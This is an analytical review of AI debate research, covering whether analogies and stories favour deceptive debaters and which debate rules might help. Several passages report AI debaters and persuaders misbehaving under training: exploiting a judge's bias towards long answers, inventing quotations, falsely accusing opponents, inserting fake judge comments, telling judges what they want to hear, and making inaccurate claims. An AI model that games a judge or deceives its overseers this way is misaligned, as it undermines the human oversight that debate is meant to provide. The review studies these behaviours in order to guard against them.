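Someone who hears two accounts can average their conclusions instead of choosing between them. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes how to do this under standard probability theory, giving each account a weight based partly on how well it explains the evidence. For example, the best-fitting account in the table puts the chance now at 83%, and the low claim with the later date puts it at 30%. If the two accounts seemed equally likely beforehand, their weights are 64% and 36%, and the weighted average is also 64%.

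In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) found that people most often give all the weight to the account that fits best, which here would mean an estimate of 83%. A deceptive debater benefits from this rule even if their story fits only slightly better than the truth, because the judge then ignores the truth completely. Some participants gave weight to more than one account, but often in a biased way. These biases frequently made people more certain whatever the evidence turned out to be. That can't be rational, because someone who knows that any evidence will make them more confident should be more confident already.

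### Weak cases and false ones

A true answer can have weak evidence. Suppose Rosa's son put the milk back in the refrigerator at five past nine, and somebody took it out just before seven the next morning. The milk is safe, but the honest debater's only evidence is that the boy usually puts things away. The deceptive debater can point to the carton on the counter in the morning. If stories help weak cases, they help the honest debater here, because the honest debater has the weaker evidence.

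We can allow for this in the deceiver's net gain. Let w be what stories add to the weaker case, in log-odds, and s what they add to the stronger one. If the deceptive debater has the weaker evidence in a fraction q of debates, the average net gain is

(2q − 1)(w − s)

Suppose stories add 0.5 to the weaker case and nothing to the stronger one. The deceptive debater's average net gain is then 0.5 if they always have the weaker evidence, 0.3 if they have it in 80% of debates, and zero if they have it in half. The advantage therefore depends on how often the honest debater has the stronger evidence, which is least certain on the difficult questions for which people want AI debate.

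A planned experiment may come closer to measuring the net gain directly. In *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, Batmanov and Galaty (2026) plan to compare new information with narrative explanations, using senders whose interests either match or conflict with those of the people they advise. This design separates helpful stories from self-serving ones, although a sender with conflicting interests is not always lying.

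Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less, because they assume that a speaker trying to persuade them would have used something better if it existed. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) explains this as a reasonable response to a speaker with an agenda. Debate judges know that both sides have an agenda, so a weak fact could count against the deceptive debater who offers it. A story might prevent this by keeping the judge from noticing how weak the fact is. But Krause and Rucker's readers, unlike debate judges, had no opponent to point out that 3 feet is only about the height of a table.

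## What experiments with AI debaters and persuaders show

The detective experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to measuring the deceiver's net gain, although it tested devices other than analogies and stories. Most experiments with AI persuaders have no opponent, and some concern political or moral opinions with no known right answer. Such experiments can show that people are susceptible to a device, but not whether it helps a deceiver more than an honest opponent.

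### Splitting the detective results

Liu and colleagues based their debates on four short mysteries about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. Judges read the debate but not the mystery, and earned an extra 50 cents for picking the side that accused the real culprit. The rewritten speeches used jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or anchoring, here meaning repeated returns to a claim from early in the debate. Each technique moved verdicts by 7 to 11 points towards the rewritten side, though none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own.

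One of the fallacies, which the researchers call moral equivalence, is close to a false analogy. In their example, a lawyer argues that filing evidence late "is no different from destroying it", since both keep the truth from the jury. The comparison ignores the intent and harm that make destroying evidence so serious. But moral equivalence was one of seven fallacies, and only 76 judges read a debate containing any of them, so its separate effect is unknown.

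The researchers reported a single effect for both sides, but readers can work out two effects from the published totals. Of the 297 people who judged a rewritten debate, 153 picked the right side and 174 picked the rewritten side. A judge who sides with a rewritten honest debater is right, and a judge who sides with a rewritten deceptive debater is wrong. If about half the judges saw each kind of debate, as the researchers planned, only one split fits both totals:

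| Whose speeches the researchers rewrote | Judges | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 72 | 51% |
| The honest debater's | about 148 | 60% |
| The deceptive debater's | about 149 | 43% |

The techniques helped both sides almost equally, adding about 0.35 in log-odds for the honest debater and 0.34 for the deceptive one, so the deceiver's net gain was roughly zero. But this estimate is very imprecise. Only 72 judges saw unaltered debates, so the data are compatible with a net gain of about 1 for either side, and a net gain of 1 for the deceiver would cut accuracy from 70% to 46%.

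The way the researchers selected debates may also have made the two effects look more alike than they are. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. If a technique worked easily for deceptive debaters but rarely for honest ones, the researchers would have discarded the honest debaters' failures and generated new versions until one worked.

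The six models' own verdicts were right 54% of the time on unaltered debates, 78% when the honest debater's speeches had been rewritten, and 28% when the deceptive debater's had been. The rise and the fall are again nearly equal, but these verdicts went through the same filter.

In several of the experiments on persuasion, another difficulty is that one side has more room to gain than the other. In the trophy debates, five of the six models already gave the right verdict on the unaltered debate, so rewriting the honest debater's speeches could win over only one more model, while rewriting the deceptive debater's could turn five. The deceptive rewrites turned two or three on average, a far larger gain by this count, but partly because more models were available to turn. Measuring the gains in log-odds partly corrects for this.

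The human judges were right only 51% of the time when nobody had rewritten anything, which is no better than chance, so the honest debaters had no advantage for a technique to take away. If judges were right 80% of the time without such techniques, the effects on each side could be quite different, as Krause and Rucker's experiments with strong and weak facts suggest.

### What the detective judges relied on

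Judges were right more often when the honest debater spoke first. The gap was largest in the unaltered debates, where they were right 75% of the time when it spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories, rather than speaking order, could explain the gap, because the honest debater spoke first in the quarterback and necklace debates and second in the other two.

However, the trophy mystery doesn't seem hard. On the website 5-Minute Mystery, readers voted its culprit guilty by 1,161 to 156, a much wider margin than the 1,040 to 742 against the necklace thief. Yet among debate judges who explained their verdicts, 51% got the trophy case right and 66% got the necklace case right. Perhaps the debates left out whatever made the trophy case easy, or perhaps the deceptive debater benefited from speaking first.

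The necklace debates show how judges can build a false story from true details. The real thief, Fiona, wore pointed heels of a kind that marks thick carpet, and the bedroom carpet was part of the evidence against her. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, had a baggy suit with large pockets and had gone to the restroom near the bedroom. Many judges focused on the pockets and inferred that he could have hidden the necklace. Of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with four of the other 16.

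The pockets gave the colonel a means to steal and the restroom gave him an opportunity, so the judges had most of a theft story even if no one told it. A ban on narratives would not have removed either fact. Advising judges to trust physical evidence is also not a reliable remedy. In the quarterback case, judges who cited physical evidence were right slightly less often than the others, and across all four cases, 69% of those who cited it still sided with the debater whose speeches had been rewritten.

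Judges were also poor at noticing the techniques. About 55% of those who read a rewritten debate reported some bias in the argument, but so did 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Judges who correctly identified the rewritten side were less likely to choose it, but they were about as accurate as the other judges (52% compared with 51%). We should expect this if honest and deceptive speakers use a technique equally often, because a judge who spots it is then as likely to discount an honest speaker as a deceptive one.

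Even the judges who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the rewritten side, although this result was barely statistically significant.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

About half the judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The debate was about a narrower question, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or was mainly exploratory research. Debaters had to argue in line with the general belief behind their answer. A deceptive debater therefore defended a false account of the whole subject, in which the false answer made sense.

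Human judges still improved, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Some of that gain could have occurred without good arguments, since judges who guessed at random after reading would have risen from 41% to about 50%. The researchers asked a separate group about a related question instead of the one debated. That group's accuracy afterwards was 58.4%, but the confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the result could have been due to chance.

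Two other results are better evidence that the debates were informative. When the researchers combined several judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. The opposite happened in the detective debates. Rewritten speeches may have made judges confident without giving them evidence, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

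The researchers also instructed an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either the true or the false general belief. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with the false belief. Both groups started about equally close to an end of the scale, so their starting points don't explain why the fall was larger than the rise. The consultant seems to have talked judges out of the truth more easily than into it. But the overall drop in accuracy, from 51.5% to 48%, could easily have been due to chance.

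When the advocates faced an opponent, they no longer persuaded judges to abandon true beliefs or correct false ones. Accuracy after a debate was 93% among judges who started with the true belief and 8% among those who started with the false one, so both groups held their original beliefs slightly more strongly. Other AI judges were easier to correct. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, accuracy among those who started with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

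Carro and colleagues found what they took to be a sign that wrong positions can persuade better than right ones. After reading a debate, panels of three or seven AI judges discussed the question, and the researchers recorded how often a judge in the minority changed sides:

| Panel | Right judges who gave up the right answer | Wrong judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
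| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, even though they had started out more confident. False answers might be more persuasive, but the researchers suggest that judges told to hold a false belief may instead have stuck to it more stubbornly. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and the reversal was statistically clear with seven judges. If false answers were more persuasive in general, mixing the models shouldn't have made such a difference. We can learn little about analogies or stories from this result, because the judges were persuading one another and the researchers didn't vary how the judges argued.

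### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A debater assigned the false answer may "believe" it, in the sense of giving that answer consistently when nobody has assigned a side, and would then be mistaken rather than lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied lying in the narrower sense of arguing against one's own belief. They asked four AI models moral and political questions repeatedly and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then debated both sides before a weaker AI judge.

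All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments for the other side tended to look better. Another AI model compared single arguments from each side without knowing which side the debater believed, and it rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent.

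Carro and colleagues think the win rates support the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. I don't think the experiment shows this. The judge picked the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, regardless of which models argued which side. AI models often share opinions, so the debaters may have won when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge already held them. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't measure net gain either.

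The models did tend to tell judges what they wanted to hear. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person inclined to take the law into their own hands. The models then often chose to defend the judge's supposed view instead of their own, which they seldom did without a description. A debater free to choose its analogies might likewise pick ones that suit the judge's prejudices.

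When AI debaters took turns, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. In the detective debates, by contrast, human judges favoured whoever spoke first.

An older experiment had more encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text the judge had not seen. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. The extra persuasiveness must therefore have helped the honest debater more than the deceptive one, leaving the deceiver worse off overall.

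But persuasiveness includes much more than rhetoric, such as skill at finding the passage that settles the question. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, honest debaters often lost because they had missed something important. If training reduces such mistakes, judges could become more accurate even while deceptive debaters benefit more from their stories than honest ones do.

### Facts and stories in one-sided conversations

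*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues. The model tried to move each person towards an assigned position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. It received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives, another was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, and the basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible.

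With the basic instruction, models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to use facts and evidence worked best, raising this to 10.6 points. The second-best instruction added 1.4 points to the basic result, so telling models to use stories added at most that much. Appealing to people's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

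This agrees with the psychological research in which plain facts persuaded better than analogies, and strong facts persuaded better outside a story than inside one. But an AI model has no personal experiences, so it has to invent them or use someone else's, and people who know they are talking to a machine may not be very moved. The newest models in the experiment also date from early 2025, and current ones may be better storytellers.

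The number of facts in a conversation seems to matter a great deal to how persuasive it is. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The claims may not be responsible for the whole effect, because the instructions differed in other ways too and the correlation is imprecise (0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99).

Many of those claims were wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 62% were accurate. With the other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. That is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. In a debate, the opponent would have to find and answer them. A debater who can't tell stories might well make many factual claims instead, which would be at least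 as persuasive as stories if judges respond as these people did.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A stronger reason to doubt that falsehood itself persuades is that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive.

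Inaccuracy may then be a side effect of trying to say as much as possible. The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidates at each turn. In the open models they tested, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false statements. Training on debate verdicts also rewards persuasion, but a debate includes an opponent who can expose false claims, and these conversations did not.

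A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. But a political position such as raising a tax is not true or false in the way that an answer about spoiled milk is, so none of these figures can show whether facts or stories help a deceptive persuader more than an honest one.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

An experiment on AI advice comes nearer to measuring net gain, because it compares right and wrong answers with and without an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a few facts about the person and an AI model's prediction. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation from the model. The researchers call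 these explanations narratives, but they were reasons written in prose, not stories about what somebody did.

The explanations didn't make people more or less accurate, but people followed the AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off.

In an analysis they had not planned, Marusich and colleagues found that people's willingness to follow the AI's wrong predictions increased at least as much as their willingness to follow its right ones, and in some groups it increased more. This might explain why relying more on the AI did not help, even though most of its predictions were right.

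This can leave people's accuracy unchanged. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. If explanations make people 3 percentage points more likely to follow a right prediction, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 points. If explanations also make people 7 points more likely to follow a wrong prediction, accuracy falls by 0.3 × 7, also 2.1 points.

The explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions more than with right ones, but people had followed the wrong predictions less often to begin with, which left more room for an increase. The AI's mistakes were also unintentional, whereas a deceptive debater chooses its explanation to mislead. And no opponent was there to point out that, for example, a student's weekend drinking has little to do with passing.

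In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change Their Beliefs* (Danry et al., 2025), people judged whether news headlines were true and received honest or deceptive explanations written by GPT-3. The deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than the honest ones did. GPT-3 is now very old, and the researchers hadn't registered this comparison before running the experiment, which makes it easier to mistake a chance result for a real effect.

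A more basic problem is that people's beliefs may have had more room to move away from the truth than toward it. Suppose people think a true headline is 70% likely to be true. An honest explanation that adds 0.85 to the log-odds raises this to 84%, a change of 14 points. A deceptive explanation of the same strength lowers it to 50%, a change of 20 points. Whenever people start out mostly right, lies will seem more persuasive than equally strong honest explanations if we measure persuasion in percentage points.

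To correct for this, researchers could compare people who start equally far from the position each explanation supports. For example, someone who gives a true headline a 30% chance of being true is 70 points away from full belief, and someone who gives it a 70% chance is 70 points away from full disbelief. If deceptive explanations still moved people more, that would be evidence that deception has an advantage, at least when nobody answers the explanations.

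### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People often have more settled views about conspiracy theories than about unfamiliar headlines, so conspiracy theories are a good test of whether AI can argue for falsehoods as effectively as against them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI model discussed a conspiracy theory with each participant and argued either for it or against it. On average, the model was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it. The two effects differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 4.0, so a large average advantage for either side is unlikely. Both kinds of conversation also affected belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned.

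The averages don't show how differently beliefs moved. When the AI argued against the theory, 16% of participants shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory, where small shifts were more common. The AI persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

The more dramatic conversions were towards the truth, but that does not mean the truth would win more debates. A debate judge has to choose an answer, so a shift in belief matters only if it changes that choice. Someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory rises from 45% to 55% has changed their verdict, while someone whose belief falls from 95% to 55% has moved four times as far and would still give the wrong answer. Many small shifts towards a false answer could therefore decide more debates than a few large shifts away from it,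 depending on how many judges begin near 50%.

The participants heard only one side, and the AI was free to use facts, analogies, stories or anything else. The experiment therefore compares honest and deceptive persuasion as a whole. The results may have been equal because the evidence was evenly matched and rhetorical devices helped both sides equally. But if the evidence against a conspiracy theory is usually stronger, something must have offset this disadvantage for the side arguing in favour, possibly stories, false analogies or evidence the AI invented.

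## What a ban would cost and what narrower rules could do

Teachers use analogies and stories because they often work, and an honest debater explaining something difficult to a judge is doing much the same job. A ban would remove that help along with the deception. Psychologists have measured what people learn from analogies and stories, so estimating this loss takes less guesswork than some other parts of the argument.

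### What honest debaters would lose

*Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes a well-known 1980 experiment that used a story as an analogy. Students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when strong rays would kill the healthy tissue on the way in and weak ones would leave the tumour alive. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, and only about 10% of students thought of it unaided. Other students had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads. About 40% of them solved the problem, and roughly another 30% did so after a hint that the story might help.

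A ban on either analogies or narratives would prevent debaters from using the story of the general in a debate about the tumour. An honest debater could still state the solution directly, so the judge wouldn't have to discover it, but the judge might find it harder to see why it would work.

Analogies also help pupils learn, on average. A Turkish thesis, *Fen öğretiminde analoji kullanımının akademik başarı ve fen dersine yönelik tutuma etkisi*, combined 54 studies of science teaching and found that analogies raised achievement by 1.03 standard deviations, which would put the typical pupil taught with analogies above about 85% of those taught without them. Broader reviews give smaller figures. *Using Similarities and Differences* (Apthorp, Igel and Dean, 2012) found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations for a mixture of comparison, classification, analogy and metaphor, though the result depended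 on what the control group did. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) found 0.50 across 57 experiments in which students compared two or more cases.

McDaniel and Donnelly report in *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation* that, in earlier work, an analogy in a science text helped readers draw correct inferences but left them knowing fewer of the basic facts. Highlighting the key words removed that disadvantage.

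*Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined 150 results from 37 articles. People understood and remembered stories better than essays by 0.55 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.48 for comprehension alone, which matters more than memory to a judge who can reread the transcript.

Part of that advantage may come from the subject matter, since a story about friendship is easier to follow than an essay about unfamiliar science. In a debate, the subject is the same whether or not the debater tells a story. Only eight of the studies tried to keep the content the same. Their average was similar, at 0.57, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 1.27. Results also varied greatly between studies, and Mar and colleagues found some signs that studies favouring stories were more likely to be published. Stories probably help people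 understand, but we can't be confident that they help when the content is the same.

### Why the cost depends on the judge

Analogies help most when people can't use what they already know about the subject. Donnelly and McDaniel (2000), in *Analogy with knowledgeable learners*, explained familiar concepts to college students either literally or through an analogy. The analogy improved scores on a multiple-choice test when the presentation discouraged students from drawing on their existing knowledge, but lowered scores when it encouraged them to do so.

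A judge who knows little about the target therefore has the most to gain from an honest debater's analogy, if the source is familiar, but is also the least able to tell when an analogy is false. A ban would give such judges more protection from false analogies but also deprive them of more help from honest ones, so it doesn't follow that the judges who know least need a ban most.

We also can't rely on judges to notice when an analogy has failed to help them. In the first experiment in *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018), 83 students read five science texts, with or without analogies, and predicted how well they would do on a test of each. Some based their predictions on superficial signs, such as how interesting a text was, while others considered whether they could explain the main ideas. Among students who had read the analogies, those who relied on superficial signs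 were worse than the others at telling which texts they had understood. The analogies didn't improve test scores in that experiment, and Wiley and colleagues revised them for the next one. Still, a judge could easily mistake familiarity with a comparison for an understanding of the case.

### Deciding what counts as an analogy

Suppose the rules forbid analogies and a debater writes, "The cell membrane acts as a gatekeeper." This seems to be an analogy by Gentner's definition, because the same relations hold in both cases. A gatekeeper and a membrane each stand at a boundary, let some things through and keep others out. But many biologists would call the sentence an ordinary description.

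The debater could write "The membrane controls what enters the cell" instead, although "controls" also suggests a person at work. "The membrane is selectively permeable" would probably be allowed, but a judge who doesn't know the term would learn very little from it. Even the word "cell" began as a comparison with a small room.

A strict definition would also exclude good evidence. If a drug cures mice, that is some reason to think it will cure people, and this reasoning goes from one case to a similar one. A lenient definition that covered only phrases such as "is like" and "just as" would miss two parallel cases told one after the other.

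Stories raise the same difficulty. If the question is who stole a necklace, each debater has to say what somebody did and why, so a ban on narrative would stop them from answering. On other questions, researchers could detect stories with a classifier like the one Nabhani and colleagues trained on Reddit comments. But it produces a score, so somebody would have to decide how story-like a speech may be.

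Telling debaters not to use analogies would probably not be enough. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", putting the truth first and confirming correct solutions. They told others to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both kinds of critic attacked solutions and quibbled over details, because the reward encouraged it.

The word limit did hold, because the researchers subtracted reward for every word over it, and a program can count words without interpreting them. To enforce a ban on analogies the same way, they would need a program that recognises analogies, and training would then favour whatever misleading comparisons the program missed.

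No AI debate experiment seems to have tested such a ban. Kenton and colleagues' instructions to their debaters don't forbid analogies or stories. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), in which ten AI models debated policy questions, has much stricter instructions, but they don't forbid analogies or stories either. Each debater had to support every main claim in its opening speech with either "evidence" or a "principle". Evidence could include real cases and their outcomes, so a debater could still argue from one case to another.

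### What debaters do instead

The closest real test of restricting debaters is an experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer during training, and it soon won on almost every problem because it had learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers.

The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Under each limit, the judge stayed good at telling right solutions from wrong ones for much longer than it did without a critic. On problems kept out of training, the solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. It reached 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, which is possible only when someone knows the answer.

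The critics found other ways to win votes. Some complained that a problem was ambiguous, for instance about whether its numbers were real or complex. These complaints occasionally won them part of the reward but rarely a majority of the judge's votes. Critics given 150 words also used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

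These substitutes worked better on a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and kept its verdicts under fifty words, critics regularly invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Solvers without an opponent learned to insert fake comments from the judge into their solutions, a trick few people would have thought to forbid. About 90% of solutions contained these comments less than a third of the way through training.

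Debaters have little use for stories in mathematics, so the experiment can't show what they would use instead. It does suggest that a restriction can help even if debaters look for a way around it, as long as the alternatives work less well on the judge. But the alternatives to stories might work just as well, since jargon and extra length also influenced verdicts in the detective debates, and AI persuaders did at least as well with facts as with stories.

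The earlier example in which a ban raised accuracy from 61% to 70% assumed that neither side found a replacement for analogies and stories. Suppose instead that the deceptive debater gains 0.6 in log-odds from jargon and selected facts, while the honest debater gains 0.1 from other ways of explaining. Accuracy is then 59%, slightly lower than with no ban.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limits also prevented critics from explaining subtle errors in enough detail, although they didn't measure how much this mattered. A short limit is probably harder on the side with the more complicated case, such as a debater answering the household budget analogy.

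### Making debaters spell out the comparison

Narrower rules could require a debater who uses an analogy to say which parts of the two things correspond, which principle the comparison relies on, and where it fails. Gray and Holyoak give similar advice to teachers. In their example, a cell is like a restaurant kitchen, with ribosomes making proteins as cooks make dishes. But kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, and the comparison leaves out how the cell regulates its genes.

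For the milk argument, the debater would have to fill in something like this:

| Unlocked car | Milk on the counter |
|---|---|
| The owner forgets to lock it | Somebody forgets to put it away |
| A thief might pass during the night | Bacteria are already in the carton |
| It is usually there in the morning | It is usually safe in the morning |

The second row shows the problem. The principle would also be easy to refute, since "things left exposed overnight usually come to no harm" is obviously false for food.

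The evidence from teaching is mixed on whether explaining an analogy makes it work better. Alfieri and colleagues note that an analogy can teach students the wrong thing unless the teacher points out the correspondences. For instance, a teacher who compares an equation to a balance should explain that the equals sign is the fulcrum. In the 57 experiments they analyzed, students learned more when they received the general principle after comparing the cases. But Ceccacci-Sawicki, Portela and Fernández, in *Are Analogies an Effective Tool for Teaching?*, reviewed 19 articles and found that how explicitly teachers presented an analogy didn't seem to affect how well it worked.

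Those studies measured how much students learned from analogies meant to help them, but a debate judge also has to detect bad ones. Spelling out a false analogy could even make it more persuasive, because Bohan and Keane found that people rated analogies more highly after working out how the parts corresponded.

A deceptive debater can also admit harmless differences, such as milk being white and the car being red, without mentioning the bacteria. It would be safer to have the opponent point out where the analogy fails. Even an honest debater may overlook the flaws in its own case. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models, the debaters' average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 73% to 83% during the debates. Since one side had to lose each time, the average should have been 50%.

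Explanations also take up space. The analogies in Wiley and colleagues' first experiment added an average of 188 words to each text, more than the longest critique Kenton and colleagues allowed. Format rules can also do harm. In a setup with no critic, Kenton and colleagues required the solver to present its work in short numbered steps. Its best accuracy was lower than without the rule, and it later misled the judge more severely. They suspect that following the format left the solver with less capacity for the mathematics.

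### Guaranteeing a reply

A debater can save a misleading comparison for the last speech, as the prosecutor in *Centeno* did. The rules could prevent this by forbidding new analogies in the final speech, or by giving the opponent an extra turn to answer any that appear.

Kenton and colleagues tested something similar by letting the solver answer the critique. This made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver's replies included capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge still seemed to focus more on the mathematics. An extra reply may therefore be most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

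Replying to an analogy also takes time. Under Prasad and Nguyen's rules, an unanswered argument counts as conceded. If that rule applied to analogies, a debater could make five analogies in five sentences and force the opponent to spend a whole speech answering them. Limiting each side to one analogy at a time would make this tactic much less useful, but it brings back the problem of counting analogies.

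The reply may also fail to undo the damage, as corrections failed to in Musolff and colleagues' experiments. A deceptive debater would have the same right to reply to a sound analogy.

### Putting the evidence before the story

An opening story may shape how the judge understands everything after it, so the judge could read the evidence first. Both debaters would list their facts plainly before either could use a story or a comparison to explain them.

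The best support for a rule that moves stories to the end is Thibodeau and Boroditsky's finding that a crime metaphor had an effect at the beginning of a report but not at the end. That was one experiment in a disputed line of research. Engel and colleagues found that the evidence that came last had more influence, so moving stories to the end might give them more influence. Looking at the record first didn't help Barron and Fries's investors either.

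Under a ban, debaters would still choose which facts to list and in what order. Pennington and Hastie changed verdicts just by putting one side's evidence in story order, so a neutral party would have to arrange the list, perhaps by date or by source. A judge who knows nothing about the subject might also struggle to understand the facts without an analogy to explain them.

### Checking quotations

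Some deception is easy for a program to catch. Prasad and Nguyen required debaters to quote the exact claim they were answering, to stop them from ignoring or misrepresenting each other. A program could compare each quotation with the transcript or the source and reject any that didn't match. This check would have caught the invented quotations that swayed Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

A quotation rule would do much less about analogies and stories, which can mislead using only true statements. It may even make a misleading selection of facts look more trustworthy, because the judge can see that each fact is genuine. Prasad and Nguyen required quotations in every debate, so their results don't show whether the rule improved anything.

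### Telling judges to ignore style

The last of these rules applies to the judge. Prasad and Nguyen told their debaters that the judge would ignore "speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation" and consider only the arguments. Six AI judges decided each debate, but they were unanimous only 38.3% of the time, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of debates even though the researchers had tried to make the topics balanced. The study had no comparison group without the rule about style, so we can't tell whether the rule helped or hurt. The results still show that strict criteria don't guarantee consistent verdicts.

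Research on jurors gives little reason to rely on such an instruction, because telling people to disregard something works only some of the time. An analogy or story is also part of the argument, so a judge could follow an instruction about style and still be misled by the comparison with the car.

It may be better to remove the temptation to persuade through style. A program could strip out bold type and capital letters before the judge reads the speeches, which would hardly hurt an honest debater. Another AI model could rewrite both sides' speeches in the same plain style, but it might remove a useful explanation or repair a weak one, so researchers would have to check that it treated both sides fairly.
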